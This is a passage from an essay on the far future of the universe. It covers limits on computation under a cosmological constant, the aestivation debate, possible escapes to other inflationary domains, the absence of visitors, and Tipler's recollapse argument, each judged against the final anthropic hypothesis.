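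Dark energy might also be a field that is changing too slowly to detect. *Current Observational Constraints on Cosmic Doomsday* considers a simple model in which the field's energy eventually becomes negative and the universe collapses. In that model, even if future observations favoured a cosmological constant, they would show only that the collapse was at least 40 billion years away. *Mapping the Cosmological Expansion* (2008) makes the general point that knowing the universe's fate requires understanding why its expansion is accelerating, as well as how it has expanded so far.

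Ćirković and Bostrom claimed too much when they said that the discovery of a positive vacuum energy refuted the final anthropic principle. The case against endless computation depends on the theoretical assumption that dark energy will behave like a constant forever, because the universe would keep cooling if w were even slightly above −1. Observation can show only that dark energy behaves like a constant today.

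Evidence that dark energy changes over time would not remove the objection to the FAH either. A field can roll for a while and then settle at a small positive energy. It would then act as a cosmological constant, with a larger horizon and a lower minimum temperature, and the original argument would apply again.

### What we can see and what we can reach

The limits that follow all assume that Λ stays constant. The first limits what anyone will be able to see. Krauss and Starkman took the local supercluster, which has a radius of about 30 million light years, as the region that gravity holds together. They based their stretching factor of 5,000 every 150 billion years on this region, and 5,000 is roughly the ratio of the final horizon to its radius. After the first 150 billion years, visible light from everything outside the supercluster will arrive as microwaves.

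After a little more than two trillion years, the factor exceeds 10⁵³. Even the most energetic gamma rays will then have wavelengths longer than the width of the horizon, and no instrument could detect them. The smallest stars may still be shining, but astronomers living near one could learn nothing new about other clusters of galaxies. These dates depend little on the size of the local region. If it were ten times smaller, the universe would need only about 40 billion more years to expand by the extra factor of ten.

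Galaxies become unreachable long before they disappear from view. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes the observable universe from the "affectable" universe, the region that something leaving here today could ever reach. We can see light from matter that is now up to about 46 billion light years away. A spacecraft leaving now at almost the speed of light could never get past today's event horizon, about 16.5 billion light years away. More than 95 percent of the observable universe by volume is already out of reach.

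According to Ord, light already on its way will eventually let us see matter that is now about 63 billion light years away. Observers who travelled as far as possible in the right direction could see matter that is now about 79 billion light years from here. Matter now more than 16.5 billion light years away could not be used as fuel.

Measured on a grid that expands with space, the edge of the affectable universe moves inward by one light year per year, which removes about one part in 5.5 billion of its volume annually. Because the return journey also takes time, a round trip at the speed of light can reach only about half as far as a one-way trip, and so covers about an eighth of the volume.

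### How many bits

Krauss and Starkman turned this into a limit on energy. In their scheme, a shell of self-replicating machines leaves here today at nearly the speed of light. Each machine converts the matter around it into radiation, perhaps by making tiny black holes that evaporate at once, and beams the energy home. Energy sent from more than halfway to the horizon never gets back, so the machines can usefully reach only an eighth of the matter within the horizon. Expansion stretches the returning radiation, and on average only an eighth of its energy survives. The total is therefore 1/64 of the energy of the matter now within the horizon, or 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules, which is the rest energy of about 2 × 10²⁰ suns.

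Dividing the available energy by the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at the de Sitter temperature gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits, the most that anyone here could ever process. They estimate that leaving the machines in place to compute and send back only results would yield about a sixth as much, because each machine soon loses contact with home.

Almost all the assumptions behind the energy figure are generous, including that the machines convert all matter, even dark matter, without losses and that they start now. The exception is that Krauss and Starkman treated the expansion as already exponential, which lowers the figure. Their own correction for this roughly doubles the energy. This much energy would also be hard to store, because it would collapse into a black hole unless it were spread over a region more than 60 million light years in radius.

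The number of bits also depends on the assumptions that each step erases information and that the temperature floor is permanent. If w were below −1, the expansion rate and the horizon's temperature would rise with time, and Krauss and Starkman find that the limits would be much tighter. The temperature would keep falling if w were above −1, and their figure would not be a limit.

It takes only about 400 doublings to get from 1 to 10¹²⁰. If computing power doubles every 18 months, as it did for decades under Moore's law, 400 doublings take 600 years. Krauss and Starkman concluded that no civilisation could keep up that pace for longer.

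A civilisation that stays at home needs a different measure. Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context* (2001), expressed the limit in bits per solar mass. With current values, the rest energy of the Sun is 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules and erasing a bit at the de Sitter temperature takes 2.1 × 10⁻⁵³ joules, so one solar mass is enough for just under 10¹⁰⁰ bits. This again assumes that all the mass becomes usable energy. Hydrogen fusion releases only about 0.7 percent of that energy, which would reduce the total to roughly 6 × 10⁹⁷ bits.

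### Whether to hurry or to wait

In *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (2002), Ćirković argued that these remote limits matter to decisions made long before the stars go out. A community that wants to achieve as much as it can over its whole history has finite resources, which shrink as stars burn and galaxies move out of reach. Through cosmology, the community can work out how large those resources are and how quickly it is losing them.

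The argument is sound if one accepts the aim, but it doesn't make haste the priority. Waiting ten million years would lose about 0.2 percent of the volume within reach, while extinction would lose all of it. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom concluded that someone who wants to maximise the total value of the future should care far more about avoiding extinction than about expanding soon. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years.

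Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Ćirković proposed another strategy in their 2017 paper on the aestivation hypothesis, named after the dormancy of some animals in hot weather. A civilisation could gather its resources early and then stay dormant until the universe had cooled. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the microwave background is now about 10³⁰ times hotter than the minimum de Sitter temperature. They argued that by waiting, the civilisation could therefore perform about 10³⁰ times as many computations with the same energy.

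Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel objected in 2019 that this assumes a computer has nowhere to put its entropy except the cosmic background. That may be true in the far future. Today the universe is full of systems well below their maximum entropy, and a computer can move its entropy into one of them, using up one bit of the system's remaining capacity for each bit it erases. This ratio does not depend on the temperature of the cosmic background, so waiting for the universe to cool does not improve it.

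The objection looks right, and it removes the reason for sleeping, but a civilisation still has reason to save. On Bennett, Hanson and Riedel's account, how much it can compute depends on how much of this unused capacity it has secured, and every star that burns unattended uses some up.

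## Ways out: other universes, recollapse and the absence of visitors

If Λ is constant, a civilisation can perform only a finite amount of computation, however carefully it conserves its resources. Ćirković and Bostrom saw migration to another domain as the only escape. This would require that other domains exist, that physics permits travel to them, and that the civilisation has enough time to build the means of travel. The second requirement is by far the hardest to meet.

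### Many domains, no road between them

In Linde's picture, a field called the inflaton drives inflation. Its value behaves like a ball rolling down a hill with a nearly flat top. While the ball is near the top, space expands exponentially. When it reaches the steep part, the field's energy turns into hot particles and an ordinary universe begins. Quantum fluctuations also nudge the field up or down at random in each region. Where the nudges keep it near the top, inflation lasts longer and the region becomes enormous. Garriga, Mukhanov and colleagues explained in *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* (1999) that for most shapes of hill, this growth outpaces the loss of inflating space elsewhere. Inflation therefore always continues somewhere, and new domains keep forming.

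Inflation is the leading explanation of why the universe is so uniform and flat, but physicists are less united behind it than textbooks suggest. Afshordi, Halper and colleagues (2026), in *Big Mysteries Survey*, polled 1,675 readers of Physics Magazine and members of the American Physical Society, and only a narrow majority chose inflation as the best explanation. At an earlier conference on black holes in Copenhagen, 44 percent chose it. Neither result measures support for eternal inflation, the further claim that the first condition needs.

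Even if there were endlessly many domains, a traveller could not get from one to another. The boundary between a domain and inflating space is the domain's own big bang, so for anyone inside, it lies in the past, and no ship can reach it, even at the speed of light. Garriga and colleagues conclude that nothing that happens in one domain can affect another. They mention one exotic exception, a form of matter in which sound travels faster than light, but inflation would probably stretch the sound waves so much that not even one oscillation would arrive within the lifetime of a star. The simplest form of the theory that would satisfy the first condition therefore rules out the second.

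### Sending a message to a new universe

That conclusion holds if Λ is zero. If Λ is positive, the inflaton has a small, constant chance of jumping back to the top of its hill by quantum tunnelling, a process that lets a system cross an energy barrier it lacks the energy to climb. The jump creates a bubble of inflating space, which produces infinitely many new domains with their own galaxies. A civilisation doomed by a positive Λ might therefore escape to one of these domains.

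Garriga and colleagues imagine putting a message in a very durable container, sending it into space and waiting for a bubble to engulf it. But black holes also appear spontaneously in a universe dominated by Λ, and far more often than bubbles. In Planck units, where the basic constants of physics equal 1, bubbles form at a rate of roughly exp(−3π/Λ) and black holes at roughly exp(−π/Λ). Since Λ is about 10⁻¹²² in these units, black holes are more frequent by a factor of about exp(10¹²²), and a civilisation would have to send more than that many containers to expect one to get through. This number has more digits than the number of bits any civilisation could process, which Krauss and Starkman put at about 10¹²⁰.

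The senders could also try to make a new region on purpose, by making a small volume of high-energy vacuum implode with the container at its centre. From outside, they would see only a black hole forming and could not tell whether a new universe had begun inside it. The chance of success is about exp(−1/H²), where H is now the expansion rate in the new region. If inflation there happens at the energies of grand unification, at which three of the four forces of nature may merge, H is about 10⁻⁷ and the chance is about exp(−10¹⁴).

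The odds improve as H rises, but the message has to shrink. The expansion would tear apart any container wider than the horizon of the new region, which is about 1/H across. The most information that fits inside is 1/(12H²). At grand-unification energies this is about 10¹³ bits, the equivalent of a thousand human genomes or a million books. A single book needs only about 10⁷ bits, which allows a higher H and raises the chance of success to about exp(−10⁸). Even then, the number of attempts needed far exceeds the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. The two formulas imply that each extra bit divides the chance of success by several thousand, so a better-engineered container would not solve the problem.

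The low odds come from tunnelling, so the remaining hope is to avoid it. Edward Farhi and Alan Guth had argued that starting a new inflating region without tunnelling requires negative energy density somewhere. Quantum fields do allow negative energy, but quantum inequalities limit its amount and duration. Garriga and colleagues find that a region large enough to inflate would satisfy these limits only at the Planck scale, where the message could hold less than one bit. However, physicists have established the inequalities only for fields that do not interact. The energy between two conducting plates, for example, appears to be permanently negative.

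Another proposal is that the curvature of space has a maximum. A collapsing black hole would then contain a new inflating universe instead of a singularity, and a civilisation could send its container there by dropping it into the black hole. Black holes, otherwise the main danger, would become the means of travel. The maximum would have to be well below the Planck scale for the message to hold much information, and there is no evidence that such a maximum exists.

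The wormholes that Ćirković and Bostrom suggest are probably even harder to make than a new universe, because a lasting wormhole needs negative energy for as long as it stays open, while starting a universe needs it only briefly. Freese and Kinney also list wormholes and laboratory universes as possible escapes from a constant Λ, but they present them as ideas for future beings to explore and don't estimate the odds.

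A message is not a surviving civilisation, but it may come close, because the container could carry a device that rebuilds its makers, perhaps including individual people in encoded form. Garriga and colleagues would count this as the old civilisation continuing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and civilisations each make more than 1/p attempts on average, the chain of descendants has some chance of never ending. An endless chain would satisfy the FAH on a generous reading.

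It would still not satisfy the FAP, which requires stored information to grow without limit. A container of limited size can hold only finitely many different messages. One of them will lead its recipients to send the most copies, and it will eventually replace the others, after which the chain passes on no new knowledge.

### Has time run out?

In their 2000 paper, Ćirković and Bostrom state the third condition as inequality 12, tᵢ ≥ τ, and call it necessary for the FAH. By their own figures, vacuum energy overtook matter billions of years ago, and humanity still cannot leave the universe, so for us τ is certainly greater than tᵢ. Taken literally, the inequality means that humanity has already failed, and that only a species that mastered travel between domains in roughly the first ten billion years could make the FAH true. Ćirković and Bostrom do not draw this conclusion, and go on to say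 that nobody can yet rule out indefinite survival.

They also discuss a requirement that the chain of events leading to intelligence begin before tᵢ. Humanity meets it, since the Earth formed about a billion years before tᵢ. This requirement is much weaker than inequality 12, because a planet that forms before tᵢ may not produce engineers until long afterwards, yet they present it as a particularly strict constraint.

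Inequality 12 is not a necessary condition. Nothing happens at tᵢ to people living in a galaxy, because gravity holds the galaxy together regardless of how distant space expands. Ćirković and Bostrom themselves accept that local energy sources may last well into the exponential phase. Even t_h, when the local supercluster is effectively alone, is a deadline only for a project that needs material from outside the supercluster.

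A better condition would be that τ comes before the matter and energy within reach fall below what the journey requires. If one galaxy can supply enough, the deadline is probably trillions of years away, since the smallest stars burn for that long. If the journey takes the resources of many superclusters, the deadline is much closer, because some of them become unreachable every year. Nobody knows how much matter and energy a journey between domains would require, so nobody can calculate the deadline.

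The order in inequality 12 is even wrong for one method. Garriga and colleagues hope to place a message in bubbles that begin to form when Λ dominates the universe, so anyone relying on them would have to wait until after tᵢ.

### Why nobody has come

Ćirković and Bostrom point out that travel between domains, if it is possible, creates a new problem, which they take from the physicist Paul Davies. In 1978 Davies objected to a model of an infinitely old universe by asking why technological communities of unlimited age did not already inhabit our part of it. The same question applies to a multiverse in which some domains are much older than ours, because inhabitants of those domains who could travel should have reached ours by now.

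A single arrival from another domain might be enough to make the visitors' presence obvious. Tipler estimates that a self-copying probe with present-day rockets would take 40,000 years to reach the nearest star, and that its descendants could be in every star system of the Galaxy within 100 million years. The simplest explanation for the absence of visitors from other domains is that nobody can travel between domains, but then the FAH is false. Ćirković and Bostrom conclude that this absence makes the FAH even less likely.

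They offer its defenders one reply, that new domains may form faster than anyone can colonise them. Let N_D be the number of domains and N_C the number that a civilisation has colonised by following the strategy that spreads it fastest in the long run. Inequality 13 is then

dN_C/dt < dN_D/dt.

They argue that if it holds, the colonised share of all domains will tend to be negligible, so it is no surprise that ours has not been colonised.

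This does not follow. If colonists settle exactly half of all domains, and half of every new batch, colonisation is always slower than formation, as the inequality requires, but the colonised share stays at one half. For the share to become negligible, the ratio of the two rates must fall towards zero. This would happen if, for example, the colonised domains doubled each time the total tripled, because the share would fall by a third at every step. The paper also states that inequality 13 puts an upper bound on the rate at which domains form, but the bound is a lower one, since domains have to form faster than colonists can fill them.

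The stronger condition may well be true if inflation is eternal. Inflating space grows exponentially on a timescale of 1/H, which is less than 10⁻³⁶ seconds at grand-unification energies. No colonist could build anything so quickly. But the numbers of colonised and uncolonised domains are both infinite in the long run, so their ratio depends on the order in which one counts the domains.

Garriga and colleagues encounter this ambiguity when they ask how likely we are to receive a message from an earlier universe. If successful civilisations start endless chains, then for each civilisation that receives no message there are infinitely many later ones that do, which suggests that we should expect a message. They prefer to compare us with the other civilisations in our own domain. It contains infinitely many civilisations, but only finitely many containers can have entered it, so the chance that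 one is near us is zero. They admit that they cannot prove this is the right comparison.

The same reasoning applies to colonists. A finite number of groups, spreading no faster than light for 13.8 billion years, would have filled only a finite part of an infinite domain, so we should expect to see no colonists even if travel between universes were possible. Their absence would count against such travel only if it would make arrivals common throughout the domain. The absence of visitors is therefore weak evidence against the FAH, and the physics of leaving a universe is a much more serious obstacle.

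### Tipler's recollapse

Tipler accepts that nobody has visited us and takes it as evidence that intelligent life is very rare. But he thinks life has no need to leave this universe, because the laws of physics require it to survive here. His argument begins with Stephen Hawking's finding that black holes slowly radiate away their mass. Hawking calculated that this radiation carries no information about what fell in, so a black hole that evaporated completely would destroy that information. This would violate unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that the present state of a closed system determines its past as well as its future.

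In *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizon Topologies, Holography*, Tipler concludes that the universe must end before any black hole has time to evaporate. A black hole as massive as the Sun would take about 2 × 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate. For that to happen, the acceleration has to stop, and a finite, closed universe has to collapse.

Tipler also argues that no event horizons can form during the collapse. If they did, the limit on how much information fits inside a shrinking region would force the universe's entropy towards zero, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Light must therefore be able to circle the universe infinitely many times before the end. Such a collapse is infinitely improbable if nothing steers it, so Tipler infers that intelligent life will be there to steer it, making infinitely many adjustments and so processing an infinite amount of information.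 The energy for this comes from gravity, because as the universe shrinks, its gravitational energy falls without limit and the energy available for use rises by the same amount.

Life has to remove Λ to stop the acceleration. In *Genesis*, Tipler starts from the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass and contributes a huge negative vacuum energy. He supposes that a positive constant would cancel it exactly if the universe contained equal amounts of matter and antimatter. Because there is more matter, the cancellation is incomplete, and the small remainder is the Λ that astronomers observe. He predicts that our descendants will annihilate matter for fuel, since this releases far more energy than fusion, and that Λ will disappear along with the matter.

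Tipler assumes the exact cancellation and the discovery of a way to annihilate matter quickly. The plan also has to work everywhere, including beyond the event horizon, where our descendants can never go. Tipler concludes that other civilisations must exist, about one in each region the size of the observable universe and roughly 10 billion light years apart. Most of them could never communicate, but each would have to carry out its part of the plan. He rules out a larger number of civilisations because they would use up their resources too soon and die out.

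At a conference at Windsor Castle, the astronomer Martin Rees objected to the first step. Like many physicists, he does not accept that an evaporating black hole would violate unitarity. Tipler replied that they still have to explain how the information gets out, and that every other explanation requires new laws of physics, while his requires only that event horizons do not exist. Tipler, Graber and colleagues had built a mathematical model of such a universe in *Closed Universes With Black Holes But No Event Horizons* by joining an ordinary closed universe containing a black hole to a final phase filled with matter for which w = −1/3. They found that all the information eventually escapes.

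The model shows that the idea is consistent, but not that our universe works this way. Tipler and colleagues expect a real collapse to be far less regular, so something else would have to remove the horizons. Tipler's proposal has the advantage of needing no new laws, but it requires him to predict what civilisations everywhere will do for the rest of time.

Current opinion among physicists gives the argument little support. It requires both that complete evaporation would destroy information and that nothing can destroy information. In the poll by Afshordi and colleagues, 54.2 percent thought black holes preserve information, either in their radiation or in a small remnant, which contradicts the first claim. Another 18.8 percent thought the information is lost, which contradicts the second. The *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025), which 85 researchers completed,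 found 53 percent for preservation and 22 percent for loss. Polls cannot settle the physics, and both surveys found disagreement, but if either popular answer is right, the argument does not show that the universe must collapse.

One of Tipler's side predictions has failed. He argued that the Higgs particle must have a mass of around 200 GeV, but the Large Hadron Collider found it in 2012 at about 125 GeV. He also predicted that the collider would produce no miniature black holes. It has produced none, but most other theories predicted the same.

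Recollapse does not depend on Tipler's argument. If dark energy is a field whose energy eventually becomes negative, the universe will collapse whether or not life intervenes. Life might then use the energy of the collapse, provided it could survive the heat and keep horizons from forming. If the collapse led to a new expansion, life might begin again. Freese and Kinney note that this new life might remember nothing of what came before, in which case it would satisfy the holistic reading of the FAH but not the individualistic one.
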